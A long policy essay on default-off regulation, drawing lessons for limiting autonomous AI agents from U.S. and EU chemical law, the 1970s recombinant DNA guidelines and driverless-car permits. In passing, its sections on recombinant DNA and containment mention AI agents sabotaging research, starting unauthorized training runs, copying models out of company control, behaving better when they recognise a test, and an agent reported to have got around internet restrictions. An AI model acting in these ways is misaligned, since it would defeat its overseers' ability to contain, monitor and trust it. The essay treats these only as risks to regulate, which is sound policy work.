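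Congress changed the default for new chemicals. Under the current U.S. Code, nobody may manufacture a new chemical until EPA has made a finding about it and taken whatever action that finding requires. EPA has 90 days, which it can extend by up to 90 more. If it misses the deadline, it normally refunds the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists five possible findings. Only one, that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", lets the company start without restrictions.

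If the information about a new chemical's risks is insufficient, EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits production. If the order only limits production, the company may manufacture within those limits while it develops the missing data. An AI regulator could similarly let agents launch small training runs under close monitoring while the developer collects evidence about larger ones.

The burden of proof has shifted only partly to companies. A company must give EPA what it knows about a chemical but generally does not have to run new tests before filing, so EPA still does much of the risk assessment. If EPA misses its deadline, the chemical now stays off the market, even if it is harmless, whereas before it could be sold without review. EPA has missed many of its deadlines, and GAO warned in 2023 that, without better planning, EPA would continue to struggle to build the workforce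 it needs to meet them.

The delays have contributed to attacks on the new default. In January 2026, a House committee held a hearing on a draft bill that would speed up decisions on new chemicals. Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats disagreed completely about whether the bill would help or harm public health. A Senate committee followed in February with its own draft on new chemicals. Neither draft had been formally introduced when the law firm Wiley compared them in *Proposed TSCA Amendments*.

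The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion draft of legislation to modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would weaken a default-off rule without changing the default. EPA must currently consider the uses of a chemical that it can reasonably foresee. Under the draft, it would consider only uses that are known, intended or foreseen as "more likely than not", so the review would exclude a dangerous use with a 30% chance of happening. A similar clause in an AI law would exclude sabotage by AI agents, since even worried researchers may consider it unlikely for any particular model.

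The Act also has a useful test for what counts as new. Even if a chemical is already on the market, a company must notify EPA before starting a use that EPA has designated a "significant new use". When designating a use, EPA considers how much companies will produce and whether the use changes the type, amount or duration of people's exposure. An AI rule could work the same way. Giving an approved coding agent permission to start training runs would be a significant new use, and running 30,000 copies of it instead of 300 might be too.

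### REACH in the European Union

Europe had its own exemption for old chemicals. The roughly 100,000 chemicals on the market before September 1981 could stay on sale with little testing, while a new one needed tests once a company sold more than 10 kilograms a year. This gave manufacturers a reason to keep using old, untested chemicals instead of developing safer ones. The REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), in force since June 2007, ended the exemption. Its Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit safety data, with more data required at higher tonnages.

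The regulation phased in the old chemicals, starting with the largest volumes and many of the most hazardous substances, with deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018. When the last deadline passed, ECHA announced that companies had registered 21,551 substances in nearly 90,000 registrations. In the United States, EPA had obtained test orders for fewer than 200 chemicals in almost thirty years.

Companies could register chemicals under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, with poor data. When a company files a registration, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) first checks whether it is complete, but the regulation expressly excludes data quality from this check. If the agency raises no objection within three weeks, the company may start production. ECHA examines the quality of only a sample of files, originally at least 5% for each tonnage band. REACH thus required companies to produce evidence,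 but weak evidence did not automatically stop a company from producing the chemical.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reviewed files on high-volume chemicals and reported in 2018 that about a third failed at least one data requirement. It could not settle many of the others without closer study. ECHA found gaps in roughly seven of every ten files it checked in those years, but it picked files it already suspected, so the German figure is a better guide to how common gaps were. Companies had often replaced a test with an argument. One common argument, called read-across, is that a chemical must be safe because a similar one is. Some of these arguments were sound, but many lacked supporting evidence.

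The Commission and ECHA agreed on an action plan in 2019, and a year later the Commission raised the minimum share of registrations to check from 5% to 20%. By early 2024 ECHA had checked about a fifth of full registrations. When a registration fails a check, ECHA demands more data, with a deadline that can be years away, and the chemical usually stays on sale in the meantime. In 2020 the Commission promised to propose a power to revoke the registrations of companies that do not comply, but by the end of 2025 it had not done so.

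REACH is stricter about substances of very high concern, such as some carcinogens. Once the Commission puts one on the authorisation list, companies must stop using it after a set date unless they obtain permission. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled a permission for two lead-based pigments because the Commission had granted it while still uncertain whether safer alternatives existed. The judges reasoned that the applicant had to prove there were none, so the Commission should have refused permission if doubt remained.

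AI developers would also be tempted to use read-across. A company that replaces its model every few months will want to argue that the new agent resembles the last one, which caused no trouble. That may be true, but a reviewer who checks only whether the safety case has all its sections can't tell. A default-off rule for AI would need people qualified to judge the evidence, and the authorization would have to lapse if the evidence turned out to be bad.

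### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument against the strong precautionary principle in the paper *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and the book *Laws of Fear* (2005). If the principle forbids any action that nobody has shown to be safe, it forbids selling a new pesticide. But it also forbids banning the pesticide, because a ban may lead farmers to use something worse or harvest less food. Doing nothing leaves the original danger in place. Nobody can prove any of these options safe, so the principle forbids them all and gives no guidance.

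In his view, people think the principle gives guidance because they notice only some of the risks. They pay attention to vivid or unfamiliar dangers and overlook illnesses that an unavailable product would have prevented. He accepts the weak version but thinks it is too obvious to settle much.

The judges in the asbestos case had reached a similar conclusion about plastic pipe twelve years earlier. Their ruling also shows a limit to the objection, because a regulator who compares the dangers on both sides will sometimes find that one side is much safer. The judges found that makers of new cars were already switching to asbestos-free brakes that appeared safe, and that a ban on asbestos brakes in those cars looked reasonable.

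The objection also treats the principle as a rule for choosing among all possible actions, while a burden of proof applies only to a defined class of them. The FDA does not need permission to refuse a drug, so the rule that drugs need approval has never paralysed it. A default-off rule for AI autonomy would be equally clear, because the agents would wait until they are authorized. Sunstein can still argue that the rule is bad because waiting also does harm, but that argument needs evidence of how large the harm is, such as Peltzman's estimates of the medicines that patients lost.

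### Replies to the objection

The philosopher Per Sandin analysed nineteen formulations of the principle in 1999 and found a common pattern, in which an uncertain threat makes some kind of action mandatory. In *Five Charges Against the Precautionary Principle* (2002), he and four colleagues replied to critics who thought that the principle prohibits everything. They argued that a sensible version applies only to threats above some level of seriousness and plausibility, and that precautionary measures must pass the same test. This answers the claim that every trivial risk triggers the principle, but it doesn't help when both the activity and the precaution pose a serious threat, as asbestos pipe and plastic pipe may have done.

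The philosopher Daniel Steel addresses that case in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that each application of the principle must specify how serious the harm must be, how much must be known about it, and what precaution follows. The same version, with the same thresholds, must not also recommend against the precaution. If several precautions pass this consistency test, the regulator should choose the one with the lowest cost. Suppose the thresholds are a fatal disease and credible scientific evidence that the product causes it. A ban on asbestos pipe fails the test if companies will replace it with plastic pipe that meets the same thresholds, whereas a ban on asbestos brakes in new cars passes.

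Steel's reply answers the charge of incoherence, but its results depend on where the thresholds are set. Someone who dislikes an activity could choose thresholds that restrict it but not its substitutes. Regulators can limit this by fixing the thresholds for a whole class of cases before anyone applies. For AI agents, the rule might apply to failures that the developer could not reverse and whose mechanism researchers have demonstrated, at least in tests. It would then cover an agent that could copy a model out of the company's control, but not one that could only waste computing time.

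Other philosophers keep a strong principle but reserve it for catastrophes. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) borrows from John Rawls the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner applies it only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in disaster. He also requires the disasters to be realistic, which rules out invented ones. Sunstein himself accepts a principle against catastrophe when probabilities are missing, provided regulators watch the costs.

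Some expansions of AI autonomy might meet these conditions, but whether they meet the condition about gains depends on how long the delay lasts. Holding back unreviewed training runs for six months gives up six months of faster research, and people could reasonably care little about that loss compared with a risk of disaster. A permanent ban would give up everything automated research might achieve, including new medicines, and few people would be indifferent to that. Gardiner's version therefore supports a default-off rule with a workable route to approval much better than it supports a ban. If regulators can put defensible figures on the probability of harm, they don't need the catastrophe principle and can compare that probability with the ratio of benefit to harm.

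Neil Manson argued in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that any version of the principle limited to catastrophes can still forbid both the activity and the precaution, because the precaution may also have a catastrophic outcome. AI developers already argue in this way, saying that if they wait, a less careful rival will build the dangerous system first, or the world will lack defences that automated research could have produced. Gardiner's requirement of realism applies to these claims as much as to fears about the agents, so the developer should have to show how a particular delay would lead to disaster. The argument about rivals is much weaker against a rule that binds the rivals too.

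## Recombinant DNA research after 1974

Laws on medicines and chemicals mainly control what companies sell, whereas a limit on AI autonomy in AI development would restrict research itself. In the 1970s, American scientists and their main funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), put a default-off rule on research with *recombinant DNA*, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. A scientist takes a small ring of DNA, called a plasmid, out of a bacterium, splices in a gene from another species such as a frog, and puts the plasmid back. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene.

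### The voluntary halt

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg and two co-workers at Stanford were preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard about the plan, telephoned Berg to object that the virus might be copied by *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975, describes the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

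Other scientists came to share the worry, and in 1973 a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into it. The academy appointed a committee under Berg, which replied in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

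The committee admitted that it based its request for a halt on judgments of "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Its members included scientists who were using the technique themselves, and they knew that the halt would delay worthwhile work. They asked for it to last until someone had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Nobody could enforce the request, and many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

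### The Asilomar meeting

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide whether the halt should end. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), by Berg and four others, concluded that most experiments could go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk. Because the estimates were largely guesswork, it recommended that containment be strict at first and change as evidence came in. It judged a few experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including copying toxin genes and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

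The scientists also proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, provided researchers first tested the weakness rigorously. They listed unanswered questions, such as how long laboratory bacteria last in the outside world and whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Molecular biologists did not usually study such questions, so the Asilomar statement called for joint work with experts on infection.

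### The NIH guidelines of 1976

NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. They set a required level of containment for the rest, using two scales that Talbot describes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983).

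Riskier experiments needed higher levels of physical containment, biological containment, or both. Physical containment ran from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was like any hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 kept air flowing inwards through the whole room. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using K-12, a strain of E. coli that laboratories had grown for decades. For EK2 and EK3, scientists altered K-12, for example so that it needed nutrients that are scarce in nature. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had to approve the evidence that the altered bacteria would die outside the laboratory.

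A scientist also needed NIH's approval before changing a project already under way. Later, anyone who wanted to grow certain organisms in volumes above ten litres had to apply to the director for an exception. Drug companies applied voluntarily, and NIH allowed large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon after the committee studied each proposal.

In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson admits that the guidelines had a serious flaw in that they contained no procedure for changing them. He thought they clearly needed revision within six months, yet they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years while officials held hearings, wrote environmental assessments and answered lawsuits. He also regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted the rules had not consulted more experts on infection, who would have known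 how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

### The evidence that loosened the rules

Those experts gave their views at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and had adapted to them. In earlier studies, volunteers who swallowed it had stopped excreting it within days. According to Talbot, the workshop led to a consensus that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot make it cause disease. This removed the most frightening possibility, an epidemic of K-12 itself, but did not fully answer the committee's worry in 1974, which was partly that E. coli might pass new genes to hardier bacteria.

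Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH and their colleagues tested the danger more directly. They used polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice and can give them tumours, because it should reveal whether bacteria carrying viral DNA could infect an animal. They inserted polyoma DNA into a virus that grows in E. coli, either as a single copy or as two copies joined end to end. The double copy was the harsher test because a mouse cell can recover a complete virus from it, whereas splicing in a single copy interrupts the viral genes. The researchers then injected the material into mice or fed it to them.

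Chan and colleagues reported that material with a single copy of polyoma DNA spliced into bacterial DNA never infected a mouse. Material with a double copy was at least ten million times less infectious than polyoma itself when injected, and it did not infect mice that swallowed it. In a companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that pure polyoma DNA injected into mice was about 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than the virus. Splicing the viral DNA into bacterial DNA had therefore made it at least a hundred times less infectious than it was alone.

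The experiment covered one virus and could not rule out some dangers, such as bacteria that make a toxin in the gut. It also came late. An opponent sued to stop it in May 1977, and a federal court refused to block it in March 1978. Under a default-off rule, an objector who blocks the safety test can keep the restriction in place indefinitely, because the developer cannot meet the burden of proof without the test.

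By 1978 scientists had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA without a known accident. By 1983, Talbot wrote, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of different recombinant copies, and no one had demonstrated an actual hazard. This record is weaker evidence of safety than the mouse experiments, since a mild infection among laboratory staff could have gone unnoticed.

The first revision took effect on 2 January 1979. It generally lowered containment, exempted the least hazardous classes of experiment, and let anyone propose a change. NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public, and then issue a decision with reasons. After that the guidelines changed about every three months.

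| Revision | Main change | Share of experiments affected |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exempts the classes with the lowest potential hazard | Not estimated |
| January 1980 | Drops the NIH filing for most work with K-12, which now needs only local notification | About 80% |
| November 1980 | Drops the filing for the riskier experiments that still needed it | 15–20% |
| July 1981 | Exempts K-12 and a few other hosts from the guidelines | About 80%, apart from some exceptions |

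The 80% is the share of studies that used K-12, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), written for Congress. Neither Johnson nor Talbot puts a number on the first exemptions. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, gives the figure for November 1980 and concludes that dropping the filing requirement had essentially ended federal monitoring of individual experiments. Within five years of the first guidelines, most of the research had moved from default-off to default-on, and scientists had needed permission for each step of that change.

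### Who had to prove what

The Office of Technology Assessment argued that if the people who bear a risk should judge whether it is acceptable, then the burden of proof falls on those who want to impose it. Scientists had accepted this burden when they agreed to the 1974 moratorium. Every later loosening of the restrictions had to present "no significant risk to health or the environment".

That standard addresses the complaint that nobody can disprove every imaginable danger. Scientists had to show only that the particular dangers people had raised were very unlikely, and they could do so for a whole class of experiments at once. The strongest versions of the precautionary principle would have required them to prove harmlessness.

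Some still thought the burden was too heavy. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, joined Allan Campbell in proposing that the guidelines become a voluntary code without penalties. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a proposal by Susan Gottesman, who chaired its working group on revision. Her proposal simplified the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required advance approval for some experiments.

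In hindsight, the early rules were stricter than the danger warranted, and Johnson writes that by 1978 NIH itself had found them unnecessarily restrictive. But the polyoma results did not exist in 1976, and a rule should be judged on what people knew when they made it. The rules also did not stop the field, since scientists had bacteria making the hormone somatostatin by 1977. A stronger criticism is that NIH kept the rules unchanged for so long after the evidence had begun to shift, which was a fault in the procedure more than in the choice of default.

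### Judges in their own case

An unnamed critic in Time's *Doomsday* said that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". The advisory committee began as 14 scientists, many from molecular biology and related fields. One critic described an early draft of the guidelines as "tailored to fit particular experiments that are already on the drawing boards". The Office of Technology Assessment replied that only a few members were working with recombinant DNA. It was more concerned about the lack of experts on infectious disease, and about NIH's mission to promote the research it was now restricting.

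The government's remedy was to expand the committee, which from the end of 1978 had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or occupational health. This did not resolve the agency's own conflict of interest. The committee had also started by considering how to do the research safely, and nobody had asked it whether the research should happen at all.

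In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided a rare check on the scientists' judgement. It halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study the research. The members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who ran a heating oil business, and none knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. They had no stake in the research and reached much the same answer as the scientists, which is some evidence that self-interest had not badly distorted the scientists' judgement.

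### Research without federal money

The guidelines bound only publicly funded scientists. At first they covered NIH's own laboratories and those it funded, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. NIH could punish violations by cutting off grants, but it had no such power over drug companies. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to all researchers, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them.

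Most companies complied anyway, and by 1983, 51 had registered their safety committees with NIH. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that industry was breaking the rules, but NIH had little means of finding out. The office noted that even among funded scientists, three known violations might mean either that the system worked or that it was missing others.

### Would the same approach work for AI?

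Scientists could meet their burden of proof in a few years partly because they could run decisive experiments at modest cost, such as testing whether mice developed a polyoma infection. Similarly, an AI developer can put an agent in a sealed copy of the company's systems, give it a chance to start an unauthorized training run, and count how often it does so and how often the monitor catches it. A bad result would be informative, but a good one would be weaker evidence than it was for polyoma because an agent, unlike a bacterium, may recognise a test and behave better during it. Some harms are also harder to detect than an infection, such as a slightly distorted analysis that leads researchers to trust an unsafe model.

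Evidence about K-12 was also valuable because thousands of laboratories used the same strain year after year, so one set of results could justify lifting restrictions on four in five experiments. AI companies have no equivalent because their models and permissions keep changing. They could create one by reserving a well-studied model for autonomous work while keeping newer models under closer review. That would mean accepting a less capable agent, much as biologists accepted weakened bacteria, and competing companies would be reluctant to do it.

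Physical containment let biologists do research before they had settled how dangerous it was. AI developers can also confine agents by cutting off internet access, limiting computing power and using credentials that expire. But an agent that helps build AI systems is useful because its code and data leave the confined environment and enter the company's products and later models, so containment protects less when people do not check that output. Containment can also fail. In 2026, OpenAI halted some training after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

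The halt lasted about seven months, and the rules that followed stood almost unchanged for another thirty months. The delay frustrated scientists, but K-12 stayed the same throughout, so the eventual evidence still applied to the organism they were using. AI agents would not stay the same for that long, so a default-off rule for AI would need reviewers who can work in weeks, or developers who agree not to change their agents during the review.

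Finally, NIH had leverage because it paid for much of the research. Its guidelines never bound privately funded research, and the most advanced AI development takes place in companies with private money. Those companies could ignore conditions attached to research grants, so an AI rule would need a law or an enforceable agreement among the companies.

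## Driverless cars in California, Arizona and Texas

NIH could impose rules only on scientists it funded, but a state can regulate any company that uses its roads. Driverless cars also resemble AI agents more closely than drugs or chemicals do, because the dispute is over how far a machine may act without a person ready to step in. California requires a company to get permission for each step towards a driverless taxi service. For years, Arizona and Texas let companies begin with little more than a promise that their cars were fit for the road.

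### California's permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it.

| Permission | What it allows | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| DMV, testing with a driver | The car drives itself with a trained driver at the wheel | Tests off public roads, driver training, and cover for $5 million in damages |
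| DMV, driverless testing | The driver's seat is empty | 50,000 test miles with a driver, a safety case, and a plan for dealing with police and fire crews |
| DMV, deployment | The public may use the car | 50,000 driverless test miles, a safety case, and no "unreasonable risk" |
| CPUC, pilot | Free rides, with or without a driver | A DMV testing permit and 30 days' experience on California roads |
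| CPUC, deployment | Paid rides | A DMV deployment permit, insurance and, if there is no driver, an approved passenger safety plan |

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new mileage and safety case requirements on 28 April 2026, with some provisions phased in over the following months. The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather, so it has milder options than suspending a permit.

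The DMV grants a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, so the company bears the burden of proof. But the standard of proof is vague, because the regulations do not specify how many crashes would be unreasonable.

A company with a permit must apply again to make important changes to its service, such as expanding to a new area. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes this process for Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. The CPUC approved Waymo's first paid driverless rides in August 2023, eight months after Waymo applied. In 2024, the CPUC's staff took six weeks to approve service in part of Los Angeles. The DMV approved a new vehicle and more of Northern and Southern California in November 2025, but Waymo did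 not file with the CPUC until late January 2026, and the staff approved the plan that August.

The staff had asked how Waymo would keep children from riding alone and protect passengers during a major disruption. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and pointed to a power cut in San Francisco the previous December. The staff set the protest aside because road safety was the DMV's responsibility and general policy belonged in a separate proceeding. Objectors may not use an application to reopen questions the CPUC has already settled. This rule keeps rivals from blocking every expansion, but it may also leave outsiders with little they can contest in a default-off process.

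The rules also leave a gap for services that keep a person in the driver's seat. Tesla sells such rides in the San Francisco Bay Area under the name "Robotaxi". According to Electrek (2026), Tesla holds the same type of CPUC permit as a limousine company, and that permit does not require the safety reports that Waymo must file. An AI company could likewise avoid a rule on unreviewed training runs by keeping a reviewer who approves everything.

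### Arizona and Texas

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a testing permit, arguing that it didn't need one while a driver sat at the wheel. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey had ordered state agencies in 2015 to support such testing. His order of 1 March 2018 allowed cars with nobody at the wheel once the company had certified that they met federal standards, could obey traffic law and would stop safely if the system failed. The state did not have to check these claims before the cars began driving.

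On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later. His order on driverless cars did not cause the crash, since the car had a safety driver and California also allowed such testing. But federal crash investigators recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application for testing, with a plan for managing such risks. Arizona instead wrote much of Ducey's approach into law in 2021.

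Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed driverless cars if they could obey traffic law, carried a recording device, complied with federal law, and had registration and insurance. Companies did not have to apply for authorization, and cities could not add rules. The legislature changed this in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* states that any company operating automated vehicles commercially has needed an authorization since 28 May 2026, including companies already on the road.

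Texas now has a default-off rule in form, but the conditions listed in FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* are close to those of 2017. The main addition is that a car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if its system fails. The list includes no test mileage or safety case. The clearest gain is that the state can now suspend, restrict or revoke an authorization. But The Dallas Express reports that the DMV is unlikely to act on a complaint unless the car could cause serious injury or death, so the state still has to find the danger after authorization.

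### What a clean record proves

How many miles should a company have to drive before a regulator believes that its cars are safe? Suppose that a car has a probability p of a certain kind of failure in each mile, and that the miles are independent of one another. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long clean record is unlikely. To set an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, a statistician rules out every value that would have given the car less than a 5% chance of such a record. The limit is the value of p for which

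(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

A company therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate of p, which is why a rate of 0.1% takes the 3,000 trials mentioned earlier.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate per mile, 0.0000000109, gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died, the 3 would become about 4.7 and the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

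Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a death rate 20% below the human one. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they can be tested with far less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars probably do no worse.

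California's new mileage requirement looks small by this measure. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that a car's injury-crash rate is below about 60 per million miles, which is sixteen times the rate Waymo gives for human drivers. The requirement can reveal gross faults, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. That evidence has to come from the safety case, through simulations, tests of rare situations and checks on the company's methods.

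The 3/n rule assumes nothing else is known about the car. A safety researcher objected to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025. He argued that no company would put a car on the road without first taking precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence it already had. He conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on the earlier confidence. A regulator who uses his method must therefore judge the company's safety case before counting its miles.

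The rule also assumes that the car stays the same. A software update can introduce a new fault, so miles driven before the update are weaker evidence of the car's safety after it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release. They recommended pilot studies and regulation designed to change as evidence comes in, which staged permits can roughly provide.

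### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

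These rates count every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, but it had three. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, published the data, and developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. The human rates come from police records for passenger vehicles on the kinds of streets where Waymo drives, with more weight on the neighbourhoods it visits most. Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 74%.

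Other limits are harder to correct. The comparison covers city streets but not freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. It does not adjust for the time of day. The human group includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, so the figures measure the benefit of replacing average driving. A sober driver in a new car would do better than that average. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with recent car models driven by people. It found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo, though Waymo took part in the research. The figures also pool many versions of the software, so good results from earlier versions could mask worse results from a recent one.

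Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful one. Its total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that distance would be enough only if no Waymo car had been in a fatal crash. In January 2025, an empty Waymo was in a fatal crash in San Francisco when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles.

Regulators had much less evidence when they made the important decisions. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) appeared while California was still considering its application for paid rides. By October 2023, two months after the approval, Waymo had driven 7.14 million rider-only miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over that distance, against 2.80 for human drivers, an 85% reduction. That was good evidence about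 injuries in general, but there were too few miles to show that Waymo matched people on serious injuries. At the current human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the 3/n rule requires about 14 million miles without a serious crash.

### The Cruise collision

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC approved Waymo's paid service and an expansion for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

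On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a blow to the side of the car and steered towards the kerb, as it was designed to do after a minor collision. The car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

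Cruise employees already knew about the dragging when they met officials from several agencies the next day, but they did not mention it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the employees had meant to let the video "speak for itself", but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this account. Its statements to the press had also described the first impact but left out the dragging.

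The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended Cruise's permission too. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, including in Texas and Arizona, where it had not needed a similar permit. In November it recalled 950 cars to change the software. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

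California's permits did not keep the faulty software off the road, because nobody had tested what it would do with a person trapped under the car. But they let the DMV act quickly when Cruise withheld safety information, which was sufficient ground for suspension. The DMV did not have to prove that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers, which would have taken millions of miles of data. A default-off rule for AI could likewise let a regulator withdraw permission when a developer fails to report an incident, without proving that its agents are dangerous.

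The CPUC's rules were unclear about what Cruise would have had to show to resume service. One decision required the CPUC to find that service was safe, while a later one required only that the DMV restore the company's permit first. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September 2026 proposal, would require a suspended company to show that it had resolved the cause of the suspension. The company would then bear the burden of proof for restarting service as well as for starting it.

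### Whether California got better evidence

Little of the crash evidence comes from California's permits. Since 2021 the federal road safety agency has required companies in every state to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and Waymo's comparison depends on those reports. Waymo has driven the most miles in Phoenix, 92.1 million, compared with 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles. It opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, almost three years before it could charge for them in San Francisco. Much of the early data came from Phoenix, which is partly why California could wait longer.

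The wait probably led to more injury crashes. Waymo's current figures imply about three fewer injury crashes for every million miles that its cars drive in place of people. If the permits delayed ten million miles of driving, they allowed about 30 injury crashes that Waymo would have avoided. The ten million is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much of the delay came from the permits rather than the difficulty of driving in San Francisco. The delay from regulation is clearer for freight. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that California excluded vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds until this year, while driverless trucking advanced in Texas.

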